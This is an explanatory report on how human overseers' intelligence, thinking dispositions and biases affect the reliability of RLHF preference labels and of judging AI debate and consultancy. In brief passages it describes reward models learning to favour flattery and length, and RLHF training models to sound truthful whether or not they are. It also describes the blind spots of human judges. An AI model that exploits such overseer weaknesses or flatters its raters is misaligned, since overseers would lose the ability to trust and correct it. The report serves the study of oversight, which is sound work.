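# Human overseers' cognitive ability and the reliability of feedback and debate judging

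## How human judgement is used to train and check AI

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots use human judgement to train and check them. Most commonly, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and the company uses many such choices to change how the system behaves. People also review actions that automatic filters have flagged as suspicious, and in one line of research they judge debates between two AI systems. In this report, an *overseer* is a person in any of these roles.

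Human overseers make mistakes, and an AI system trained on their verdicts can learn those mistakes. Psychologists have long studied whether some people make fewer mistakes than others, and why, through research on intelligence, habits of thought and resistance to bias. Little of this work has reached AI companies. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that researchers have rarely applied decades of findings on distorted judgement to the rating of open-ended text, which is much of what overseers do.

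### From one choice to a changed AI

The standard training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the process with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and choosing one or two points that the audience should remember.

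In *preference labelling*, a labeller sees the two answers side by side and marks a preference on a scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while an early one from the AI company Anthropic had eight points and no option for a tie. If the labeller marks the warmer answer as slightly better, developers commonly discard the "slightly" and keep only the fact that this answer won.

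The stored choice then helps to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that predicts what overseers will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual formula turns the gap between two scores, s₁ and s₂, into the probability that a person would choose the first answer:

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73 per cent chance. Training on each labelled pair slightly raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The change is largest when the model had predicted the opposite choice.

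In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. The labeller who preferred the warmer reply has therefore helped set the tone of replies that no labeller saw, such as those about exam nerves or job interviews.

This process does not establish that the chosen answer is right. As Lambert points out, the labeller may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers, and the model can still learn something useful from the comparison. But if labellers consistently prefer answers with a certain feature, that feature will earn a high score whether or not it makes an answer better.

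The kind of error overseers make matters because random errors average out over many labels, while systematic errors do not. If labellers err at random on three comparisons in ten, the better answer still wins about 700 of a thousand similar comparisons, and the reward model learns the right order. But if seven labellers in ten prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model learns the wrong order, and collecting more labels only reinforces it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the likely sources of systematic error. Lambert's book offers a more reassuring rule of thumb, that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while labels from AI judges are consistent and biased. However, it also warns of several biases that labellers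 pass on to models, including preferences for flattery and longer answers.

Human labels are also expensive. Lambert puts the cost of one at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI judge. Developers therefore use AI judges for much of the routine comparison, and in mathematics or programming a program can often check the answer instead. Some studies that combined human and AI labels got the best results by sending the difficult cases to people. If that becomes standard practice, human judgement will matter most in the cases that are hard to judge.

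### When the AI knows more than the overseer

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as saying what a photograph shows. They can judge other tasks but not perform them. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether the robot managed one. In a third group of tasks, a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one even after seeing it, because the result is too complicated or its flaw too subtle.

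Preference labelling works for the backflip, but it works less well when labellers cannot assess the result, which happens more often as AI systems improve. In an example from AISI, human judges cannot tell whether a program will run just from reading it.

A labeller who cannot tell which of two programs works can still pick one based on visible features, such as tidy layout or a confident explanation. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models to sound truthful whether or not they are. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system trained on human verdicts might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people say are best.

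*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI. They reduce a question that the overseer cannot answer to easier ones that the overseer can. For example, an AI assistant might point out possible errors or split a long piece of work into parts small enough to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that existing protocols assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly, whereas in hard research experts will still disagree about some parts. They might disagree, for instance, about how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is secretly pursuing its own aims. Splitting the work still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how far that holds for this kind of research is an open question.

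### Debate and consultancy on the same question

*Debate*, proposed by Irving and colleagues, is a form of scalable oversight in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In their example of choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge only has to assess the final point, without considering every possible destination or remembering the passport. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

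In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. The judge may question the AI before deciding whether to accept its answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate and as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge faces one unreliable expert who argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

They tried both protocols on questions about science-fiction stories that the experts had read and the judges had not. The software highlighted verbatim quotations from the story, so the judge could trust those, but anything else an expert wrote might be false. One question was why the Soviet agent Pashkov, in a Cold War spy farce called *The Cool War*, sold small arms to a pair of Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them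 to cause trouble for the Americans.

In one consultancy, a human expert had to defend the wrong answer. The expert's strongest evidence was a line in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States, and the expert cited it repeatedly. The expert also quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. The judge was suspicious and later asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the scapegoat theory. The expert offered the Cubans' later arrest with a cache of weapons and called the theory a tough sell, but didn't mention that an invoice for ammunition later turns up in a stolen car, where it points to the Cubans. The judge settled on 60 per cent for the wrong answer, remarking that the expert might be hiding evidence.

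Another judge saw a debate on the same question between two copies of GPT-4, a model far weaker than those of 2026. The debater for the scapegoat theory brought up the invoice in its opening speech and later quoted the line about the stolen car. Its opponent did not deny that the Cubans had been framed, but called the framing one more layer in a strategy of disruption. After four rounds the judge still gave each answer 50 per cent. The debate had brought out a piece of evidence that the first judge's questions had not, but the second judge still had to weigh it and notice that framing the Cubans for theft is an odd thing to do if one wants them free to trouble the Americans.

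Michael and colleagues scored their judges on their stated probabilities as well as their choices. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge put on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. This rule rewards judges whose confidence matches their accuracy. The misled judge in the consultancy, who had left 40 per cent on the correct answer, the scapegoat theory, got about −1.3 before the penalty for extra rounds. A judge who had left only 10 per cent on it would have got about −3.3, and one who had stayed at 50 per cent would have got −1.

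### Why people give wrong answers

Irving and Askell gave several reasons to expect wrong answers from people. One is bias. People asked a direct question tend to answer from quick intuition when slower deliberation would serve them better, and they tend to favour their own group. People may also lack the necessary knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on details of both medicine and law, and some questions involve more fields than any one person has mastered. Another reason is limited cognitive capacity, since nobody can work out the best transit system for a city in their head, however fair-minded and well read they are.

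The remaining reason is that the right answer sometimes depends on the community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to give back. In some communities, the right thing may be to return at least half. Irving and Askell suggest that asking earlier players how much the second player *should* return could reveal this, but asking how much most players *do* return would not. A cleverer overseer from outside the community would have no advantage in this case.

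Calling an answer wrong requires some idea of a right one. Irving and Askell define the right answer as roughly what the person would say if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge available and unlimited time to think. They admit that this may not be well defined for real people.

Seven years later Geoffrey Irving was among the authors of a second diagnosis, this time from AISI. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), name five bottlenecks in the supervision that people can provide:

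- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- limits on attention and on throughput, the amount of work people can get through
- trouble with counterfactuals, that is, with working out what would have happened had things gone otherwise
- expertise-limited verification

Bias and missing expertise appear in both lists. The item on attention and throughput puts the older point about capacity in more practical terms. AISI worries about auditors who must stay alert for the rare harmful action in a stream of AI actions that are nearly all harmless. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgements. Intelligence does little for some of these bottlenecks, because even a brilliant overseer has limited working hours and only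 one set of values.

### Four meanings of "a good overseer"

Good judgement can refer to several strengths that are easily confused. *Cognitive ability* is what intelligence tests measure, including reasoning with new material and holding information in mind. A *thinking disposition* is how a person tends to use that ability, such as whether they look for evidence against their own view. *Subject knowledge* is what they know about the topic. *Calibration* is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated person is right about 80 per cent of the time when they are 80 per cent confident.

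Four people checking an AI's answer to the malpractice question might each have only one of these strengths. A gifted mathematics student can keep a fifteen-step argument in mind and see where it contradicts itself, but knows no medicine or law, uses the talent to defend a first impression, and feels certain whenever an argument is elegant. A retired neighbour always asks what the other side would say and readily changes her mind, but she loses track of long arguments, has no relevant training, and says she is 90 per cent sure of everything. A clerk with thirty years in a hospital's claims office knows the rules and the usual injuries by heart, but gets lost when an argument takes an unfamiliar form, dismisses whatever contradicts the first reading of the file, and is always completely confident. The fourth person cannot follow the argument, knows nothing about the subject and has no interest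 in hearing the other side, but judges their own reliability accurately, saying they are 55 per cent sure and being right 55 per cent of the time.

This last overseer is nearly useless but does little harm if whoever collects the verdicts takes the stated confidence into account. AISI suggests testing this by giving less weight to unsure choices and to poorly calibrated raters. The clerk does more harm if the confident errors are counted at full weight, and more still if other clerks share the same blind spot, because the error is then systematic.

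Irving and Askell argued that judging ability is not the same as knowledge, and cited evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", and suspected that debate might work only with judges above some threshold of ability. But their description of a strong judge seems to combine cognitive ability with disposition, since such a judge can follow an argument they could not have come up with and drops a bias once a debater exposes it.

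Different kinds of oversight also call for different strengths. Choosing between two replies to a panicking user takes little reasoning. The judges of the Pashkov question had to see what a planted invoice implied and keep asking questions when something seemed to be missing, but they needed no knowledge of the Cold War. Asking whether more intelligent overseers would give more reliable verdicts therefore means asking which of the four strengths is lacking in preference labelling, in debate and in consultancy, and whether training people, selecting them or pooling their verdicts can make up for it.

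## What intelligence and thinking dispositions each predict about bias

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have spent decades studying whether intelligent people are less biased. They conclude that cognitive ability helps people avoid some biases, mainly when the task contains a cue that their first thought may be wrong, but makes little difference to other biases. Thinking dispositions, or how people tend to use their ability, matter separately. Other psychologists suspect that studies understate the importance of ability because single tests of bias are crude.

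### Why ability and disposition come apart

*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) lists working memory, perceptual speed and efficient recall as cognitive abilities. Its examples of thinking dispositions include collecting information before making up one's mind and matching the strength of an opinion to the strength of the evidence. More working memory is usually an advantage, but a disposition is easier to overdo, since a person who always looked for one more point of view would never reach a verdict.

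Intelligence tests show little about thinking dispositions because their instructions spell out what to do and their questions contain no especially tempting wrong answer. Tasks from research on heuristics and biases, the study of mental shortcuts and the errors they cause, do contain one. In the best-known example, participants read about Linda, who cares deeply about discrimination and has joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely, but it fits Linda so well that people choose it anyway. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer but still felt drawn to the wrong one, as if a homunculus in his head were shouting at him to read the description.

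Someone who can answer an exam question about probability may fail the Linda problem, because nothing in it indicates that it tests probability. Stanovich and Toplak regard this as the strength of such tasks, because they measure whether people use a skill unprompted. Overseers are usually in the same position, since nobody tells them which skills they will need to judge the next answer.

### Getting past a first response

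In another well-known problem, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

To do better, a person first has to notice that this answer needs checking. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. The person then needs the knowledge to find the right answer, in this case school algebra. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so b is 5 cents. Finally, the person needs enough mental capacity to set aside the 10-cent answer and finish the calculation.

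Stanovich calls the knowledge needed for such tasks "mindware". His *Overcoming Miserly Processing* divides errors on these tasks into those that come from saving mental effort and those that come from gaps or faults in mindware. Replacing a first response also involves what he calls cognitive decoupling, or keeping an imagined possibility separate from one's current beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak treat starting to decouple as a matter of disposition and sustaining it as a matter of ability. A person who never doubts the answer of 10 cents and a person who loses track of the algebra may give the same wrong answer, so the error alone does not show whether disposition or ability was lacking.

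Almost every adult has the mindware for the bat and ball, but other problems require more. Suppose an automatic filter watches an AI system that takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. The filter flags nine of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which is about 100. Only about nine flags in 109, or 8 per cent, are therefore correct. A reviewer who knows how often the filter flags harmful and harmless actions may still feel almost certain that a flagged action is harmful. This mistake is *base-rate neglect*, which means ignoring how common something was to begin with. A reviewer who has never learned to count cases in this way could make it despite being intelligent and suspicious of first impressions.

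Among 216 undergraduates, numerical skill was directly associated with better answers to probability problems only in those who also had fairly high general ability and fairly reflective dispositions. The others apparently did not use their skill.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

The bat-and-ball problem is the best-known item in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. He designed the test to measure the tendency to override a wrong first response and think further. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that scores on this short test predicted performance on a wide range of bias tasks better than measures of cognitive ability, thinking dispositions or executive functioning (the control of attention and impulses).

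Psychologists disagree about why. The questions are arithmetic problems, and scores rise substantially with cognitive ability, so the test might just be a short intelligence test. Toplak and colleagues reply that it still predicted bias after they statistically controlled for their other measures. They think its advantage is that people have to show reflection instead of reporting it on a questionnaire. However, because no measure of ability is perfect, some of what remains after a statistical correction may be ability that the other tests did not measure.

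Another objection is that people who answer correctly may not be overriding a wrong intuition. Thompson (2018) gave participants problems in which a stereotype conflicted with the statistics, and told them which of the two to go by. Lower-ability participants did better when going by the stereotype, while higher-ability participants did better when going by the statistics and had trouble ignoring them when told to, even under a tight deadline. For the higher-ability participants, the statistical answer seems to have been the intuitive one. An able person might likewise see at once that the ball costs 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem.

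In a pre-registered experiment with 1,706 participants, making people slow down improved their performance on well-known bias problems only slightly at best. The improvement should have been much larger if reflection were mostly a matter of slowing down. A high score on the Cognitive Reflection Test is therefore better understood as a sign of several strengths, including number skills and well-trained intuition, than as a pure measure of the habit of thinking twice.

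### Biases that ability does little to reduce

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many classic biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction fallacy (the error in the Linda problem), base-rate neglect, and framing effects, such as judging a treatment differently when a doctor gives its survival rate instead of its death rate. They also included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it.

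In one of the experiments, some participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4 per cent of them said the United States should ban its sale. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, for which it was true, and 51.4 per cent of them said Germany should ban its sale. The gap was wider when participants were asked whether the car should be kept off the streets (73.7 against 39.2 per cent). Participants above the median in cognitive ability showed as much national favouritism as those below it.

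Each person in this experiment saw only one version of the question, in what psychologists call a *between-subjects design*. Anyone who had read both versions would have seen that the two cars deserved the same treatment, and this would have alerted them to their bias.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that more able people did better at avoiding four other biases:

- denominator neglect, such as preferring a bowl with eight winning tickets in a hundred to one with a single winner in ten
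- probability matching, which means spreading guesses in proportion to how often each outcome occurs, when always guessing the commoner outcome would win more often
- belief bias, which means accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true
- matching bias, in which people test a rule by turning over the cards that it mentions instead of the cards that could break it

Stanovich and West explain the difference partly by whether the task signals that a first response needs overriding. Tests of belief bias usually give this signal. In one, the instructions told participants to assume that all things smoked are good for the health, however false that seemed, and to decide whether it followed that cigarettes are good for the health, which it does. People with more ability are better at setting their beliefs aside once they know they must, but without a warning they are often no likelier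 than anyone else to notice that they need to.

In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) repeated part of this work with 404 adults, nearly all from the United States and Canada. They also used a between-subjects design, and checked whether the gap between the two versions of each task shrank as ability rose. It shrank for belief bias, as expected, but not for the conjunction fallacy. It also shrank for anchoring, which Stanovich and West had found unrelated to ability, though the statistical evidence for the anchoring result was weaker.

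It is less clear whether intelligence predicts outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. Mandel and colleagues found less of it among the more able participants in their experiment, which they believed agreed with the 2008 studies. But the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* cites the same studies and lists outcome bias among the effects that are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs.

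Higher ability may occasionally make a bias worse. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) tested 86 people and found pronounced framing effects among those with high working memory and none among those with low working memory. They suggest that people with more capacity take in more of the wording, so it affects them more. With such a small sample, the result is only a reason not to assume that extra capacity always helps.

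### How separate are rationality and intelligence?

A correlation near zero may mean that two things are unrelated, or that researchers measured one of them badly. Psychologists often test a bias with one or two questions, and a person's answer to a single question depends heavily on chance. The *reliability* of a test, from 0 to 1, expresses how consistent its scores are. Low reliability shrinks a correlation according to a standard formula:

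observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Suppose the true correlation between ability and resistance to a bias is 0.5. If the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and the single bias question only 0.3, researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.24. In a between-subjects design, individuals have no bias score because each person sees only one version. Researchers have to compare the size of a gap across groups, and detecting such a difference takes many participants.

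Many of the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general population. If the spread of ability among students were two-thirds as wide as in the general population, a correlation of 0.4 in the population would fall to about 0.28 among students.

Stanovich and his colleagues acknowledge that student samples cover a narrow range of ability, but reply that several of their correlations were practically zero. A narrow range shrinks a correlation but doesn't reduce it to zero. They also defend between-subjects designs as more realistic, citing Daniel Kahneman's remark that "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment". A labeller who rates a flattering answer seldom sees how they would have rated a blunt one with the same content.

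One way round the reliability problem is to give people several tests of rationality and several of intelligence, and estimate what each group of tests has in common. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, did this with 331 participants. The rationality tests' common factor correlated with general intelligence at 0.54. This is a much stronger link than most single tasks would suggest, but the two still share only about 29 per cent of their variation. The rationality tests had something in common even after the researchers removed the part due to intelligence. However, not all of them fitted the common factor, so it is doubtful that one general trait of rationality covers every bias.

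These results can be reconciled with those of Stanovich and West. Intelligence predicts a person's average performance across many bias tasks fairly well, but it predicts much less well whether they will avoid a particular bias that nothing has warned them about. Avoiding particular biases may matter more for training AI, because a reward model learns a systematic error from overseers who share one, even if they reason well on most other problems.

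### What open-mindedness adds

*Actively open-minded thinking* has proved the most useful disposition for predicting bias. In the questionnaire that Stanovich and Toplak recommend, respondents rate their agreement with 13 statements on a six-point scale. Disagreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", for example, raises the score.

Stanovich, West and Toplak used an earlier version with 30 statements alongside their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 subtests on topics ranging from probability to overconfidence. Open-mindedness scores correlated with performance on all 20 subtests, and they improved the prediction for 17 of them even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Open-minded people were also less superstitious, with correlations of −0.44 among university students and −0.59 in an online sample, and less likely to believe conspiracy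 theories.

The 17 subtests show how widely open-mindedness matters, but not how much it adds on each. Mandel and colleagues found weaker support for open-mindedness. It correlated with ability at 0.37 in their first experiment. In their second, more open-minded people showed less of only one of the six biases tested, outcome bias, whereas more able people showed less of three. The short questionnaire and single task per bias may have hidden some effects, but the ability results had similar limits, since the ability test had only ten questions.

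The wording of a questionnaire can also distort its results. Other researchers had reported correlations as strong as −0.70 between open-mindedness and measures of religiosity, and Stanovich and Toplak traced much of this to the word "belief". A religious person asked whether people should revise their beliefs in light of evidence may think of God, while a secular person may think of something trivial, like preferring Pepsi to Coke. When one team replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit they overlooked the problem for years, perhaps because everyone who wrote the statements was secular. A company that chose overseers with one of the older questionnaires might have turned away religious applicants because of how they interpreted the word "belief".

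### Myside bias

*Myside bias* is the tendency to evaluate or look for evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Neither intelligent nor open-minded people show less of it, even though open-minded thinking is supposed to be its opposite.

In the 1980s David Perkins and colleagues asked people to list arguments about a controversial issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less related to how many they produced *against* their own position. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues later asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some of which supported their opinions and some of which did not. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds, but they went easier on the experiments that supported their opinions to the same degree as everyone else. Stanovich and West examined 15 opinions that were biased by people's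 circumstances, such as smokers' views on the dangers of second-hand smoke. The more able group was no less biased on any of the 15.

Toplak and Stanovich found the same for thinking dispositions. On several issues, people gave more arguments for their own side than against it, and neither open-mindedness nor enjoyment of thinking was related to how lopsided their lists were. In one study by other researchers, conservatives and liberals who scored high on open-mindedness disagreed more about climate change than those who scored low. A later study did not find that open-mindedness was linked to either more or less disagreement between the two sides.

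Stanovich and Toplak call the result disconcerting and explain it by the kind of belief involved. A visitor to another planet would readily accept being told that all the roses there are brown, but would argue if told that left-handed people are morally inferior. The second claim conflicts with a conviction, a belief to which someone is emotionally committed. Anyone can check whether health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but whether Americans spend too much on it depends partly on values, so data alone can't settle the question. Belief bias, which ability does reduce, mostly involves checkable claims. Myside bias mostly involves convictions, and setting a conviction aside may take far more detachment than solving the Linda problem.

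Their evidence also suggests that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. People who are very one-sided on one subject are not especially likely to be one-sided on another, but some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. An employer might therefore be unable to find a group of overseers who are free of myside bias in general, and it would make more sense to ask which subjects provoke it. An overseer who compares two answers about gun control is at risk, but one who judges why a fictional Soviet agent sold some weapons probably has no conviction to defend. It is less clear what happens when an overseer forms an opinion during the task and becomes attached to it.

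### Prior belief and the quality of arguments

In a debate or consultancy, the overseer must judge the quality of arguments. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, tested whether people can do this without being swayed by whether they agree with the conclusion. Their American participants first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated the quality of one argument on each topic. Good arguments gave solid evidence, while bad ones relied on faults such as circular reasoning or on the claim's popularity.

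*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) found that participants rated good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with an argument mattered about three times as much as whether it was good. Stating an opinion first might have made people think it was supposed to count, so in a second experiment half of the participants rated the arguments first. The result was the same, even though this group was considerably less educated than the first.

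For the third experiment, the researchers wrote arguments that contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, followed by opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that matched their own political leaning. Since the evidence was the same in both, their beliefs must have caused the preference.

In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) repeated the rating task with 112 Americans, who rated argument quality on a six-point scale. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones. Each step towards agreement on the seven-point belief scale added 0.20 points, so people who thought a claim extremely true rated an argument for it 1.2 points higher than people who thought it extremely false.

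The comparison between 1.2 and 0.68 needs some care because it sets the widest possible difference in belief against one particular difference in quality. The self-contradictory arguments still contained respectable evidence, and worse ones would presumably have widened the gap in quality. In an earlier experiment with 152 participants, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) found that arguments resting on a famous person's endorsement were rated even lower than self-contradictory ones.

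Belief in a conclusion also raised the ratings of good and bad arguments for it by about the same amount, so people who agreed with the conclusion could tell good arguments from bad ones about as well as people who disagreed. This suggests that an overseer's opinion should do little harm when both arguments support the same conclusion. In a debate, the arguments support opposite conclusions, so the opinion favours one of them. Experiments with actual debates are needed to measure how much prior beliefs affect judges' decisions.

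It may be reasonable to let prior beliefs count to some extent. Someone who already has good grounds for a claim is right to be suspicious of an argument against it. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a probabilistic model of argument in which prior belief should affect how strong an argument seems. But the researchers told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true. Overseers who confuse the two may reward an AI for agreeing with their own beliefs.

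Part of the cause may be that people examine unwelcome arguments more closely. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and so judged them weaker. This may help to explain why intelligence does not remove the bias, since an able person is also better at finding objections.

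### The bias blind spot

People generally consider themselves less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. In a typical experiment, participants read a description of a bias and rate how strongly they show it and how strongly the average person does. When Mandel and colleagues did this with 653 adults, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.20 for oneself and 4.73 for others.

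Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had larger bias blind spots, as did people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking. They saw themselves as less biased than others, but generally did no better on the bias tasks. The study relied on participants' own reports of their scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which people may misremember or inflate. Another team also used self-reported SAT scores but asked about social biases instead of cognitive ones, and did not find the pattern.

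Mandel and colleagues gave participants a short intelligence test. The size of the blind spot correlated with ability at 0.20 in both experiments, and with open-mindedness at 0.16 and 0.19. The effect is small, because a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the differences between people. The reason for the correlation with ability also differed between experiments. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased. In the second, they rated themselves about as biased as other participants rated themselves, but rated other people as more biased.

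The way the blind spot is measured may produce some of it. Participants read that people in general show a certain bias, and are then asked about the average person. It would be odd to rate that person as unbiased, but participants can more easily see themselves as exceptions. Consistent with this, 74 per cent of participants in the first experiment placed others above the middle of the scale, and ratings of others varied less than ratings of oneself. Mandel and colleagues think this explanation fits their data better than the idea that people who see themselves as less biased really are less biased.

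For nearly all of the biases tested, people with a larger blind spot were just as biased as people with a smaller one. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the judgement of everything else. An overseer's assurance that they are less biased than their colleagues is therefore almost no evidence that they are, and it is no stronger when the overseer is highly intelligent.

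### Which biases each strength predicts

The table compares the findings for each bias. The results for open-mindedness come mainly from Stanovich and Toplak's review of many studies. In those studies the same person often answered every version of a task, so the results are not directly comparable with the between-subjects results for ability, where each person answered only one version.

| Bias | Do more able people show less of it? | Do more open-minded people show less of it? |
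|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Yes | Yes in the review by Stanovich and Toplak; no in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues |
| Denominator neglect, probability matching, matching bias | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome bias | Yes in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues; accounts of the 2008 studies differ | Yes |
| Anchoring | No according to Stanovich and West; yes according to Mandel and colleagues | No |
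| Conjunction fallacy | No in between-subjects designs | Yes in the review; no in the experiment by Mandel and colleagues |
| Base-rate neglect | No in between-subjects designs | Yes |
| Framing effects | No; one small study found more bias with higher working memory | Yes |
| Halo effect, self-serving bias | No | No |
| Myside bias | No; the belief at stake matters more than the person | No |
| Bias blind spot | No; it is slightly larger | No; it is slightly larger |

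## Which labelling errors matter in preference training

With enough labels, random labelling errors average out, but errors that labellers share do not. The formula behind most reward models can be used to calculate how many labels are enough.

### Fitting scores to choices

The formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single score, and that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Turned round, it gives the score difference that would explain a given split of votes, where p is the share of labellers who choose A over B:

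s(A) − s(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 70 per cent of labellers prefer A to B, A leads B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. If 70 per cent also prefer B to C, A leads C by 1.69 points, and the model predicts that 84 per cent would choose A over C, even if nobody has compared the two. Only the differences between scores affect these predictions, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

Developers usually have just a few votes on each pair, so they cannot read the scores off the votes directly. Instead they train the reward model, a neural network, to minimise a penalty, which for each labelled pair is

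−ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The penalty is 0.31 if the network scored the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored the rejected answer one point higher. To lower the average penalty, the network has to learn to detect features that chosen answers tend to share. These might be correct arithmetic and relevant advice, or numbered lists and a confident tone.

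### Random errors

Suppose that labellers know which answer is better, but with probability e they record the wrong one because their attention lapses. If a share p of them would choose A without any slips, the share who actually choose it is

p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Slips on a share e of the labels multiply the majority's lead by 1 − 2e, which shrinks it but does not reverse it as long as e is below one half. With slips on 20 per cent of labels, a 70–30 split becomes 62–38. The better answer still wins, but its smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. Because the uncertainty in an estimate falls only with the square root of the number of labels, making up for the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

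*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a training method that corrects for randomly flipped labels. It proves that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount that grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n), where e is the flip rate, n is the number of labels and d is the number of adjustable parameters. The proof covers a simplified model and assumes that developers know the flip rate.

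| Share of labels flipped | Remaining share of the majority's lead | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 35% | 30% | 11 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Preference training therefore needs about seven times as many labels when 35 per cent of them are flipped as when 10 per cent are. At a dollar per label, a job that costs $16,000 with the more careful labellers would cost $111,000 with the less careful ones.

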